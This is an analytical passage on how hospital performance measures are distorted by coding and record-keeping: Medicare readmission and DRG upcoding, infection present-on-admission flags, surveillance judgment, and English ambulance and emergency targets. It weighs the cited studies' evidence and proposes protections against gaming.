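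The timing of the increase in recorded diagnoses supports this account. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) used 48 million discharges to look for a jump on January 1, 2011, in the number of condition categories per patient. These are the groups of related diagnoses that Medicare uses in risk adjustment. The average count jumped by 18.4 percent. It rose by 17.7 percent for the conditions in the readmissions program and by 17.9 percent for all others. Hospitals trying to avoid readmission penalties would have had more reason to add diagnoses for the penalized conditions, so the near-equal jumps suggest that the form was responsible.

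One result in the same study fits gaming better. After hospitals qualified for federal bonuses for using electronic records, they recorded more condition categories for patients with the penalized conditions but slightly fewer for everyone else. However, the average DRG weight of the penalized conditions fell at the same time. A hospital coding for money would normally want both the category count and the DRG weight to rise, so the result is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy.

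### Rescoring as a test

Evaluators can reuse Ody's method wherever a score depends on records and the recording rules have changed. They keep only the information the old rules allowed, recalculate expected results for every year, and compare the new trend with the official one. The difference between the two is the part of the official trend that comes from recording.

The evaluator has to choose which diagnoses to keep. Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, describe a check by Tsugawa and colleagues, who tracked how common five conditions, including diabetes and kidney failure, appeared to be before and after the form changed. When they kept all 24 secondary diagnoses, patients seemed to become sicker. When they kept eight at random, patients seemed to become healthier, because a random choice from a longer list often leaves out the serious ones.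 Keeping the first eight worked best, because hospitals tend to start the list with the diagnoses that best predict readmission.

This test would miss a hospital that replaced a mild diagnosis with a severe one in third place, because the third code counts in both versions. It also assumes that hospitals have no reason to reorder their codes. That was a fair assumption for old claims, since nobody filling them in knew that a researcher would later discard every code after the ninth.

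A cruder check is to drop the adjustment. MedPAC (2018) found that raw readmission rates, which extra secondary diagnoses cannot change, also fell faster for the program's conditions than for others, so coding did not create the whole difference. But other factors can distort raw rates, including the growth of observation stays and any real change in how sick the patients were.

### How much of the fall was real

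Removing the coding effect does not settle whether the program caused the rest of the decline. When Ody and colleagues used the same number of diagnoses throughout, the decline in readmissions still accelerated by 0.22 percentage points a year more for penalized conditions than for other conditions. But the penalized conditions started from a higher rate, so the same percentage decline would produce a larger drop in points. For example, a 10 percent decline lowers a rate of 20 percent by 2 points and a rate of 15 percent by 1.5. In percentage terms, the difference was about half a percent a year and was not statistically significant. Ody and colleagues concluded that the program either did nothing or reduced readmissions throughout the system, including for conditions and hospitals it did not penalize.

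Gupta reached a more favorable conclusion by comparing hospitals that faced stronger and weaker penalty incentives. He attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses to the penalty, and he also found a fall in heart attack deaths. He estimates that better care accounts for about half of the decrease in readmissions. He attributes the rest to hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively, which is gaming unless the patients they turned away did just as well without being admitted.

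Gupta's result is compatible with the coding papers. Every hospital got the longer form, so the form alone would not make hospitals with more to lose improve faster, unless their patients also had more diagnoses to add. But the published shares cannot all describe the same decline, because two-thirds and 48 percent add up to more than the whole. Ody's figure is a share of the speed-up in a risk-adjusted rate, so subtracting one study's percentage from the other's would give a meaningless number.

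Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, dispute Gupta's method. Gupta used each hospital's readmission rate in 2006–07 to predict how much the penalty would threaten it. This works only if hospitals with high and low rates would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Ziedan and Kaestner rebuilt the analysis and found that the trends for heart attack and heart failure were already diverging up to three years before the penalties, though pneumonia passed this check. They also doubt the size of the effect. Their rebuilt analysis estimated that the penalty cut heart attack readmissions by 22 percent, although one review estimated that hospitals could prevent 27 percent of all readmissions.

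Ziedan and Kaestner's own estimate relies on a bend in the penalty formula. A hospital with a ratio of 1 or less paid nothing, and above 1 the penalty grew with the ratio. If larger penalties led to larger improvements, the relationship between the ratio and later readmissions should also bend at 1, but they found little sign of that. Their method does not assume parallel trends, but it would miss a response that was equally strong above and below 1, such as a national campaign that every hospital joined for fear of penalties.

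Writing before this exchange, with an earlier version of Gupta's paper, Ody and Cutler thought the program had probably prevented between one readmission per 300 admissions and one per 100. That range still seems reasonable, though an effect of zero is harder to rule out than it was in 2019. The evidence that the longer form inflated the decline is much stronger, because it rests on a visible change in the claims and a simple recalculation.

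### Coding for payment

Readmission penalties reward heavier coding only indirectly, while DRG payment rewards it on every bill. The best evidence that hospitals respond comes from a price change they did not choose, which Dafny (2005) examined in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* Many DRGs came in pairs, and until 1988 a patient went into the higher-paid group if they had a complication or were over 69. When Medicare dropped the age rule, older patients without complications left the higher group, so its average cost rose, and so did its price relative to the lower group.

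The price gap widened by different amounts in different pairs, so Dafny could test whether hospitals changed their coding in response. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, moved more patients into the higher-priced group where the gap had grown most. She found little sign that they admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively. This is unusually good evidence about a single feature of a payment system, because the reform changed relative prices while hospitals, forms and coders stayed much the same.

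Public ownership does not seem to prevent the problem. Anthun (2021), in *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, studied 11 million inpatient stays in Norway, where nearly all hospitals are publicly funded and DRG payments made up 40 to 60 percent of their budgets. Where DRGs came in pairs, with and without complications, the share of patients in the group with complications rose from 27.9 percent in 1999 to 44.0 percent in 2006 and then leveled off. Anthun sorted every year's patients with the same version of the software, so changes in the grouping rules cannot explain the rise. But Norway had introduced DRG payment only in 1997, and hospitals learning to record complications they had previously left out would also produce a steep rise and then a plateau.

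*Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* (Gluckman, Spinelli and colleagues, 2020) examined 62 million US hospital stays from 2012 to 2016 in the 20 DRG families that cost the most. In 15 of them, the share of patients in the highest-paid category rose. At 2016 prices, the 2016 mix of patients cost $1.2 billion more than the 2012 mix would have. The stays include patients with other insurance, priced at Medicare's rates, so the figure is not what Medicare overpaid.

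The $1.2 billion is also a net figure. Coding shifts added about $2.2 billion in 15 families and removed about $1 billion in the other five, more than half of it in sepsis. Heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease account for $930 million of the increase. All three are in the readmissions program, which Gluckman and colleagues suggest may have led hospitals to document them more carefully. The shift in categories raised the average payment for a heart failure patient by $525 in 2016.

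The study looked for signs that patients had really become sicker and found few. Scores for other illnesses rose in only four of the 20 families, and adjusted death rates rose in two of the 19 with data. But these figures describe patients *within* the highest-paid category. If more patients truly belonged there, the category would grow and its average patient could stay as sick as before. The falling death rates in eight families are more suggestive of heavier coding, because adding milder cases to a category would lower its death rate, but so would better treatment. The study shows that payments rose with the coding, but not how much of the coding was wrong.

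Private Medicare plans have an even more direct reason to code heavily. Medicare pays a plan a monthly amount for each member, which rises with a risk score based on the member's recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) tracked the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county as private enrollment grew, because healthier people tend to choose private plans and this would distort a direct comparison of members' scores. If people received the same diagnoses in both systems, switching between them would not change the county's average. The average rose by an amount that implied scores 6 to 16 percent higher in private plans than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

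Heavier coding brings a private plan an extra $720 to $1,920 a year for a member who would otherwise bring in $12,000. Coding was heaviest where the insurer and the doctors were part of the same organization. A DRG pays for a diagnosis once, at the stay where it is recorded, whereas a plan can profit from a diagnosis recorded at any doctor's visit during the year. The plans' coding may soon affect hospitals too, because readmission penalties now cover private-plan members. If CMS uses the plans' diagnoses to estimate these patients' risk, heavier coding by a plan will raise a hospital's expected readmissions.

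### Palliative care codes in England

A single code can strongly affect the hospital standardised mortality ratio, an English measure of hospital deaths that the company Dr Foster popularized. The ratio is a hospital's deaths divided by the number expected, multiplied by 100. In the traditional model, a palliative care code raises a patient's expected risk of death. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths, as many as expected. If it adds the code to 100 patients and this raises each one's expected risk from 10 to 50 percent, expected deaths rise by 40 and the ratio falls from 100 to about 96.

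Some of those patients may well have been receiving palliative care that the old record omitted. But hospitals also give palliative care to patients who are dying because their treatment went wrong, and the code then makes an avoidable death look expected. Kidney disease that a patient had for years before admission does not raise this problem, because the hospital's care could not have caused it.

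The NHS's own Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, by contrast, leaves palliative care out of the calculation of expected deaths, and the NHS publishes each hospital's use of the code separately. A hospital therefore cannot improve this indicator by adding the code, but one with a specialist palliative care unit may look worse than it is. Comparing a hospital's position on the two measures gives a rough version of the rescoring test. A large difference would suggest that its standing depends on the code, though the measures also differ in other ways. Finding out whether the code was justified would require reading the patients' notes.

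### Which protections work

Ignoring some diagnoses to guard against heavier coding also makes the adjustment less complete, and the present adjustment already misses a lot. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, estimated the effect of sickness that diagnoses fail to capture. Where private plans attract the healthier patients, those left in traditional Medicare are sicker than their records indicate. Correcting for this would have moved $284 million to $297 million a year between hospitals, more than half the value of all penalties. The estimate assumes that differences in care do not explain the pattern, but it gives an idea of how much money hospitals could gain or lose if a designer discards useful information.

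Medicare's readmission measures draw on diagnoses in claims from the 12 months before admission. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* explains that the measures also use diagnoses from the stay itself, unless these could be complications of the hospital's care. This exclusion prevents a hospital from getting credit for harm it caused. Ody and colleagues argue that using earlier claims makes gaming harder, because a hospital would have to code more heavily before it knew which patients would later count. This is a good argument, but nobody has compared hospitals with and without the rule. The rule also did not prevent the 2011 distortion, because the earlier claims had moved to the longer form as well. And since many patients return to the same hospital, coding all patients more heavily would still benefit the hospital eventually.

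**Counting a fixed number of codes** has the most direct evidence, since keeping only the first nine diagnoses removed almost half of the apparent speed-up in the readmission decline. It would also sacrifice little accuracy. Sukul and colleagues found that recorded conditions added 3.8 percentage points to the c-statistic of a model predicting readmission before the longer form was introduced and 4.7 points afterward, so the extra room added less than one point. However, the evidence comes from old claims, on which the ninth position had no special importance. If Medicare counted only nine diagnoses, hospitals would have a reason to list the nine most valuable ones first, and no study has tested how much of the protection would remain.

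**Fewer severity tiers.** Dafny's results give some support to narrowing the price gap between categories, because hospitals upcoded more where the gap grew more. The case for reducing the number of categories is only theoretical, and not very strong unless the price gap shrinks too. Using the invented weights of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 from the first section, suppose Medicare merges the top two categories at 1.25. A hospital no longer gains $3,425 by moving a patient from the middle category to the top, but its gain from moving a patient out of the lowest category rises from $2,055 to $3,767, which strengthens the incentive to upcode milder cases. Norway's paired categories had only two tiers, and the share of patients coded as complicated still rose by more than half. Among Gluckman's two-tier families, the share of coronary stent procedures in the highest-paid tier grew from 17.9 to 25.2 percent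 in four years.

When CMS updates hospitals' capital rate, it removes the growth in recorded severity that it attributes to coding. Since 2018 it has also cut private plans' risk scores by 5.9 percent, the minimum the law requires. These across-the-board cuts protect the budget if CMS correctly estimates how much growth came from coding, but that is difficult to estimate. MedPAC is still unsure how much of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions after 2014 came from coding.

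A uniform cut does not make upcoding less profitable for any one hospital. Suppose half of all hospitals raise their recorded severity by 6 percent without cause and the other half code as before. Medicare then lowers every payment by 3 percent to offset the average increase. The hospitals that upcoded still gain about 3 percent, while those that didn't lose about 3 percent and have a stronger reason to upcode the next year. Geruso and Layton's range of 6 to 16 percent suggests the same unfairness among private plans, since a 5.9 percent cut would roughly cancel the extra coding at the bottom of that range but leave most of it at the top.

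## Who records the result, and the case of hospital infections

Heavier coding changes the result Medicare expects of a hospital. With infections, the hospital also records the actual result. Medicare cannot see whether a patient caught an infection in the hospital or arrived with it, so any penalty depends on whether the hospital's billing staff, its infection team, a laboratory or an outside body records this.

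### Billing staff and the present-on-admission flag

Before October 2008, Medicare could pay a hospital more when a patient caught an infection there, because the infection counted as a complication. Medicare then stopped paying extra for certain conditions it considered reasonably preventable, including bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in a large vein), urinary infections from catheters, and severe pressure ulcers.

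The rule relies on a flag that the hospital's coders attach to each diagnosis to show whether the patient had the condition on admission. *Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation* explains that a severe pressure ulcer counts as a major complication, but Medicare ignores it when setting the payment if it developed after admission. With the invented weights from the first section, the hospital would receive $10,273 for a patient with no other complication if the coder flags the ulcer as present on admission, and $4,794 if not.

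Calderwood, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Centers for medicare and medicaid services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, studied 65 million Medicare stays at 3,291 hospitals from 2007 to 2011. After the policy began, coders flagged 82 percent of line infections and 91 percent of catheter infections as present on admission, which protects the hospital's payment. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the share of catheter infections without this flag fell from 99.8 percent in 2007 to 10.7 percent in 2011. That drop is weak evidence of gaming, because hospitals did not have to supply the flag until January 2008. The number of catheter infections on claims changed little, from 6,172 in 2007 to 6,448 in 2011.

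The policy also took away very little money. Calderwood and colleagues found that even when an infection was flagged as hospital-acquired, payment changed for only 0.4 percent of stays with a central line infection and 5.7 percent of stays with a catheter infection. A patient sick enough to need a central line often has another major diagnosis that keeps the stay in the same payment group. The policy therefore gave hospitals little financial reason to prevent infections or to lie about them.

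Reviews of patients' charts disagree about how often the present-on-admission flag is wrong. *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Bastani, Goh and Bayati, 2019) describes a review of 80 records at the University of Michigan, where coders had flagged 18 hospital-acquired catheter infections as present on admission. Calderwood said in an interview (*Coding Changes Limited Penalty Impact From CMS Hospital-Acquired Conditions Policy*) that these made up at least a third of the infections carrying the flag. A federal review of a few hundred records from around the country found very little misreporting. For diagnoses in general, *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* (Triche, Xin and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which the flag agreed with the chart for 74.3 percent of records and another, using Australian codes, in which it agreed 93.4 percent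 of the time.

Some of these errors have innocent causes. Seventeen staff who check quality reports at one hospital told Bastani and colleagues that coders lack medical training and depend on doctors' notes, which are often sparse. Coders at the Michigan hospital said they could not take a diagnosis from nursing notes unless a doctor confirmed it. Doctors sometimes start antibiotics without ordering the culture that would establish an infection. But financial incentives can also contribute to the errors. Some billing software fills in the higher-paying diagnosis by default, and a coder with an unclear case can leave it there. Hiring someone to check the coding can cost a hospital more than the penalties it would avoid.

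### Using state rules to detect misreporting

Chart reviews are too small to show how common misreporting is, and before-and-after comparisons don't work because the flag was new, so Bastani and colleagues compared states. By January 2008, 26 states required hospitals to report certain harmful events, separately from Medicare. These states did not tie hospitals' pay to their results, but they could inspect hospitals and fine them for deliberate misreporting.

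The team classified a state's rules as strong if hospitals had to supply at least two of three things: the patient's medical record or billing number, a detailed description of the event, and its identified cause. Eight states qualified: Connecticut, Florida, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and South Dakota. The team then analyzed about 920,000 Medicare stays from 2009 and 2010, looking only at line and catheter infections.

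The method depends on what goes into each of the two reported rates:

reported as present on admission = infections the patient brought and the hospital found in time + hospital-acquired infections relabeled as brought in

reported as hospital-acquired = hospital-acquired infections reported correctly + infections the patient brought but the hospital found too late

"In time" usually means within 48 hours of admission. Hospitals in states with weaker rules reported more infections as present on admission and fewer as hospital-acquired. Most possible causes of differences between states would not produce this combination.

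| If hospitals in weak-rule states had... | Reported as present on admission | Reported as hospital-acquired |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | Higher | Higher |
| Better infection prevention | Same | Lower |
| Faster detection at admission | Higher | Lower |
| More relabeling | Higher | Lower |
| **What the team found** | **Higher** | **Lower** |

Faster detection would also fit the data, as would sicker patients combined with better prevention. The team argues against both explanations by noting that hospitals in the weak-rule states had slightly higher death rates (16.3 percent versus 15.8 percent for heart attack) and did worse on tasks with a time limit, such as giving antibiotics before surgery. Those measures concern general care, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a hospital prevents or detects infections.

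After adjustment for patients' health, strong rules were associated with 0.121 percentage points fewer infections reported as present on admission and 0.052 points more reported as hospital-acquired. The second figure is less reliable. States might have adopted strong rules because their hospitals had an infection problem, which would also produce more reported infections. To address this, the team predicted which states would have strong rules from their taxes, government spending and labor regulation, and used the prediction in place of the actual rules. This assumes that those factors affect reported infections only through the reporting rules. Before any adjustment, the gap in hospital-acquired infections was just 0.008 points (0.086 percent of stays against 0.078 percent), so nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the adjustments. If the increase in hospital-acquired infections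 is not real, the lower rate of infections reported as present on admission could be explained by sicker patients in states with weaker rules.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that hospitals in the weak-rule states relabeled 10,817 hospital-acquired infections a year as present on admission, or 18.5 percent of the 58,520 infections those hospitals reported that way. They call the estimate conservative because it assumes that hospitals in the eight strong-rule states never relabel. But it is conservative only if the adjustment for patients' health is complete, which is hard to guarantee with claims data.

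Their estimate of the cost to Medicare, about $200 million a year, is much less reliable. Line infections make up only 1,561 of the relabeled cases but account for $173 million of the total, with a confidence interval from $2.2 million to $989 million. The team multiplied the number of cases by an estimated cost per infection, which was $110,800 for a line infection. But Medicare pays mainly by DRG, and Calderwood's team found that the flag almost never changed the payment for a line infection. If the relabeled infections were similar, correcting the flags would have saved Medicare only a small fraction of $200 million. This also makes careless coding a more likely explanation than deliberate fraud, at least for line infections.

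The study's comparison of reporting rules is its most useful part for a designer. Requiring hospitals to identify the patient was associated with less apparent relabeling, perhaps because a state inspector can then find the chart. Rules that covered the patient, the event and its cause were associated with the largest drop in infections reported as present on admission. The estimated effect of merely having a reporting system on hospital-acquired infections was 0.053 points, almost the same as for strong rules, and it narrowly missed significance. Bastani and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that merely having a system made no significant difference.

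### Infection teams and where judgment enters

Hospitals also count infections outside the billing system. Infection preventionists, who are usually nurses or other specialists, review patients' charts and apply standard definitions from the National Healthcare Safety Network, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance system. *Healthcare-associated infections and conditions in the era of digital measurement* (Classen, Rhee and colleagues, 2024) cites studies which found that when Medicare stopped paying for certain infections, the number on hospital bills fell suddenly, but the number counted under the surveillance definitions did not fall with it. This is the clearest evidence that it matters who records the result, because the two counts cover the same infections in the same period.

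Medicare then moved to the surveillance definitions for its newer programs. The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, which penalizes the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, still includes one claims-based score in its average. Its six measures therefore rely on three kinds of recorder.

| Who records | Measures | What can shift the count |
|---|---|---|
| Billing staff | Safety events such as falls | Which diagnoses the coder lists and flags |
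| Infection team | Line, catheter and surgical infections | Whether the team decides the case meets the definition |
| Laboratory | *C. difficile* infections, and drug-resistant staph (MRSA) in the blood | Whether and when doctors order a test |

No outside body records any of the six. The CDC holds the infection data, but hospitals supply them.

The definitions of hospital infections leave a lot of room for judgment. When a patient with a central line develops a fever and bacteria grow in a blood sample, the infection team must decide whether the bacteria came from somewhere else, such as an infected abdomen. If the team decides they did, the hospital does not report a line infection. *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure* (Schrank and Madaline, 2025), a debate over a possible replacement measure, describes teams checking other possible sources before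 they settle on the line. Hospitals do this differently, and some reviewers are inexperienced. For surgical infections near the skin, one criterion is simply that a clinician diagnosed an infection, and clinicians often disagree about this, according to *Automating surveillance for healthcare-associated infections* (Shenoy and Branch-Elliman, 2023).

A hospital can use that room for judgment to report fewer infections without falsifying anything. For example, 10 patients a year might have bacteria in the blood and two plausible sources for it. If the team attributes 3 of these cases to the line instead of 6, the hospital reports half as many line infections from this group, although an honest team could also arrive at 3.

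### What validation has found

Schrank and Madaline cite several statewide studies in which hospitals had markedly underreported line infections. They also cite a survey in which most hospital epidemiologists thought the existing infection measures could be gamed. Underreporting is easier to show than its cause, because a team that misses cases for lack of time and a team that explains them away both report too few.

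A survey in California suggests that some of the errors come from misunderstanding the reporting rules. In 2021, Barahmani, Parriott and colleagues sent it to all 401 of the state's general acute-care hospitals, and 345 replied (*Findings from healthcare-associated infections data validation attestation in California general acute-care hospitals*, 2022). The person in charge of infection reporting at each hospital applied the rules to three invented cases. About 76 percent of the answers were correct. Respondents got all three cases right at 171 hospitals (49.6 percent), two at 110, one at 52 and none at 12.

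Nobody gains by answering a test case wrongly, so these errors look like confusion. Barahmani and colleagues do not report whether the mistakes would have led hospitals to report too many infections or too few. If the errors go both ways, they make hospital rankings less accurate without making hospitals as a group look better. In the survey, 93 percent of hospitals said that only infection preventionists or hospital epidemiologists decide which infections to report. At the rest, other people have a say, possibly including managers or doctors with a stake in the result. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers had not yet compared them with audits of real cases.

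Validation also covers the denominator of the infection rate, which is the number of days on which patients had a line or catheter. A hospital that overcounts those days looks safer. With 6 infections in 4,000 line days, the rate is 1.5 per 1,000, but if the hospital counts 4,400 days, it drops to 1.36. Shenoy and Branch-Elliman explain that a hospital can submit computer-generated counts only after they have been within 5 percent of a manual count for three consecutive months in each reporting location. If one month falls outside the range, the three months start again.

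This check assumes that the manual count is right. In a system of 10 hospitals, the manual and computer counts of line days disagreed in 71 percent of units, and when researchers investigated the disagreements, the computer count was right 97 percent of the time. Another study found the manual count more reliable. A validation rule can therefore force a hospital to match a less accurate record, and it takes up staff time that could go to preventing infections.

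### Whether the penalties reduced surgical infections

Researchers evaluating the penalty program must also choose whose record to trust. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, tested whether infections fell after two operations that the program covers, colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy. He used a national sample of hospital discharges from January 2012 to September 2015 and compared the change in infections for these operations after penalties began in October 2014 with the change for four groups of other operations.

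None of the eight comparisons showed a significant effect. The estimates ranged from 2.9 fewer to 4.2 more infections per 1,000 operations, and adding data for 2016 and 2017 did not change the conclusion. The confidence intervals do not rule out a modest benefit of up to about 8 fewer infections per 1,000 colon operations. When Gai used a different set of billing codes to identify infections, he found 5.4 to 7.7 fewer per 1,000 after colon surgery, but he gives this result little weight because the set omits several relevant codes.

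Gai counted infections from billing codes, whereas Medicare scores these operations using infection teams' reports. The two often disagree. Gai's data also have no present-on-admission flag. They cannot link a patient's stays either, so they miss infections that appear only when the patient returns to the hospital. If better care had prevented some infections, these data might not show it. If infection teams had only become more willing to explain cases away, the program's scores would have improved while Gai's data showed no change.

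Gai mentions a study by Wood and colleagues (2024) that did find significant reductions in hospital-acquired conditions, at 2,896 hospitals between 2013 and 2020. The two studies cover different years and conditions, so comparing them doesn't establish that reported scores improved while patients did no better. An earlier study of Michigan hospitals also found no added improvement from the program. Gai's result is weak evidence that the penalties failed to prevent surgical infections, and it cannot show whether hospitals gamed the reports.

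### Laboratory results and testing habits

A laboratory has no reason to decide that bacteria came from the abdomen instead of the line. Surveillance for *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, and for MRSA in the blood relies on test results and dates. The measure that Schrank and Madaline debate would extend this to nearly all bloodstream infections. It counts any blood sample taken on or after the fourth day in the hospital that grows a harmful bacterium or fungus, so a computer can apply it without anyone reading the chart.

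But a laboratory can find an infection only if a doctor orders the test. Suppose 40 patients develop bloodstream infections after their third day, and doctors take blood cultures from 36 of them. If every test is accurate, the hospital reports 36 infections. If doctors become more reluctant to test and take cultures from only 28, the count falls by 22 percent, and 8 more patients go without a test that would have guided their treatment. Schrank and Madaline, who argue against the measure, warn that hospitals could also draw too little blood or start antibiotics before taking the sample, either of which makes a positive result less likely. The resulting overuse of broad-spectrum antibiotics would encourage resistant bacteria.

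Testing *more* can also lower the count if it is done early. The hospital that Bastani's team visited encouraged doctors to take cultures from every new patient, so that infections already present would not later count against it. This makes the record more accurate for patients who arrived infected. But a culture can pick up harmless bacteria, and a positive result on the first day could make it look as if the patient arrived with an infection that developed later.

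Doctors also have good reasons to order fewer tests, since a needless culture can lead to needless treatment, so a fall in testing doesn't prove gaming. The sensible protection is to publish the testing rate beside the infection rate. Schrank and Madaline recommend requiring this before Medicare pays hospitals on the new measure. Classen and colleagues describe a sharper check that the CDC has planned for *C. difficile*, which counts patients treated for it without a test. A doctor who suspects the infection but avoids the test will usually still prescribe the drug, and the prescription will appear in the pharmacy's records. The check would miss patients who get neither the test nor the drug.

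Removing judgment also makes a measure less relevant to the quality of care. In a study of almost 1,800 bloodstream infections at 13 hospitals, expert reviewers considered 36 percent preventable and only 19 percent very likely preventable. Patients whose immune systems are weakened by cancer treatment, for example, can develop infections from bacteria in their own gut. But current surveillance does not cover 39 percent of the preventable infections, including some from ordinary intravenous drips.

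When Medicare stopped paying for infections, the surveillance definitions resisted relabeling better than billing codes did. Laboratory measures should resist it even better, because no one has to decide where an infection came from. That is a prediction based on their design, and the warnings about reduced testing are predictions too. There is even less evidence for outside recorders. Bastani's results support giving outsiders enough detail to find the patient's chart, which is different from having them write the record. Even England's hip fracture registry depends on information that hospital staff enter.

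### Waiting lists that NHS trusts check themselves

NHS trusts, the organizations that run England's hospitals, keep the waiting lists that the government uses to judge them. The standard is that 92 percent of patients on the list for planned treatment should have waited no more than 18 weeks. Trusts also validate their own lists by checking whether each patient still needs to be on them, and they have been paid for this.

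Waiting lists include patients who appear twice, have already had treatment elsewhere, have died or no longer want the operation. Removing these entries makes the list more accurate and helps the trust plan. But wrongly removing a patient, such as one who missed a letter asking whether they still wanted surgery, improves the figures just as much. Suppose a trust has 10,000 people waiting, 6,000 of them for 18 weeks or less, so it scores 60 percent. If it removes 500 of the longest waiters, its score rises to 63.2 percent, although it has treated nobody.

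The word "validation" therefore covers two arrangements. In infection surveillance, it can mean that a state health department compares a hospital's reports with its charts. On waiting lists, the trust that benefits from a removal also decides whether the removal is right. Paying for the checking is reasonable because it takes staff time, but paying for each name removed would reward mistakes as well as corrections. Paying for each record checked, whatever the outcome, would cover the same work without that incentive. Someone outside the trust could estimate how many removals were wrong by contacting a random sample of the people removed and checking whether they still needed treatment.

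## Thresholds, rankings and sliding scales

The rule that converts a hospital's score into a payment determines how much the hospital gains from altering a few records. Under a cutoff, the whole reward or penalty depends on whether the hospital reaches a fixed score. A ranking penalizes the hospitals that do worse than the others, whatever their scores. A sliding scale changes the payment slightly with every change in the score.

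Suppose each hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, has $1 million at stake, and is scored on the percentage it treats on time (all figures are invented). Staff relabel ten late patients as on time, which raises the score by one point. Under a cutoff, a hospital loses the $1 million if it scores below 95 percent. Under a ranking, each hospital in the lowest-scoring quarter loses the $1 million, and hospitals expect the score needed to keep it to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 90 and 100 percent. Under a sliding scale, payment rises evenly from nothing at 80 percent to $1 million at 100 percent.

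| Payment rule | Value of ten records at 94.5 percent | Value of ten records at 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Ranking | $100,000 on average | $0 |
| Sliding scale | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Altering ten records earns a hospital near the line 20 times as much under the cutoff as on the sliding scale. A hospital far from the line gains only on the sliding scale. Which rule produces more false records therefore depends on how much effort and risk of discovery the people altering them face. If the effort and risk for ten records are equivalent to losing $80,000, only hospitals near the line have a reason to alter them, under the cutoff or the ranking. If they are equivalent to losing $20,000, every hospital on the sliding scale has a reason too.

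### The eight-minute ambulance target

The best evidence on cutoffs comes from English ambulance services, which had to reach 75 percent of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. From 2002 to 2005, the government also rated each service from zero to three stars every year. A service that reached fewer than 65 percent of category A calls in time got zero stars. The government publicly named zero-star services as failing, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs.

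Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that the reported figures improved greatly. Three of 32 services met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. The lowest score rose from 42 to 68 percent. The ratings did not count how many less urgent calls a service reached within eight minutes, and the lowest score on that measure fell from 35 to 27 percent.

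Wales had the same target, with the same deadline for meeting it, but no star ratings. When its ambulance service missed it, the Welsh government lowered the target to 65 percent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Scotland also reached fewer than 60 percent of these calls in time, and Northern Ireland reached 51 percent in 2005–06. All four countries used the same eight-minute cutoff, so the comparison is better evidence about the consequences attached to a cutoff than about the cutoff itself. But it covers only four countries, two of which set later deadlines, and auditors in Wales blamed the missed targets on old vehicles, inflexible shifts and poor management.

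Some of the English improvement was false. Inspectors found that about a third of the English services had "corrected" late times, and some records showed a spike at exactly eight minutes. In an honest record, the number of responses falls unevenly from one minute to the next, with no sudden change at eight minutes. To test suspicious records, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of responses between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most cases where they judged the change significant, the actual number fell outside the range expected by chance. One service had a spike at every minute because its staff rounded times that they entered by hand, so a spike is evidence of gaming only when it occurs at the target alone.

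The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections added at most 6 percentage points to a service's score, while scores had risen by up to 20 points since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was real. Hamblin, who worked for a health care regulator, did some of this analysis.

The six-point limit covers only altered times, but services could also improve their scores in ways that leave no spike. Suppose a service has 1,000 category A calls and reaches 700 in time. If it downgrades 67 of the late calls to a less urgent category, its score rises to 75 percent and every recorded time is still accurate. Staff at many services alleged that this happened, although the inspectors found hard evidence only once. A later audit, in 2006, found that six of 31 services had misrecorded response times. Some had downgraded calls after the ambulance arrived late, and others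 had started the clock late, which shortens every recorded time without creating a spike.

Ambulance services had plenty of room to choose how they classified calls. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of emergency calls placed in category A ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent across services. Bevan and Hamblin consider the ambiguity in classifying calls more troubling than the altered response times. They wanted services to report how many cardiac arrest patients regained a heartbeat, which would have shown whether faster recorded responses were helping patients, but the star ratings never included this measure.

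### The four-hour emergency target

The four-hour target for emergency departments also combined a cutoff for each patient with a cutoff for the hospital. By 2011–12, a hospital that met the four-hour limit for fewer than 95 percent of patients in any week was fined about $300 for each patient who exceeded it, while the average payment per patient was $140. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes software that alerted staff as a patient approached the limit, and employees whose job was to track how long patients had been there.

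In the early years of the four-hour target, hospitals found several ways to meet waiting limits without treating patients sooner, according to Bevan and Hood. Some made patients wait outside in ambulances until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours. Some met a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Others cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the period when they knew the government would measure their performance. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said so. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, or count from an earlier moment than the hospital does, so the gap does not measure false recording.

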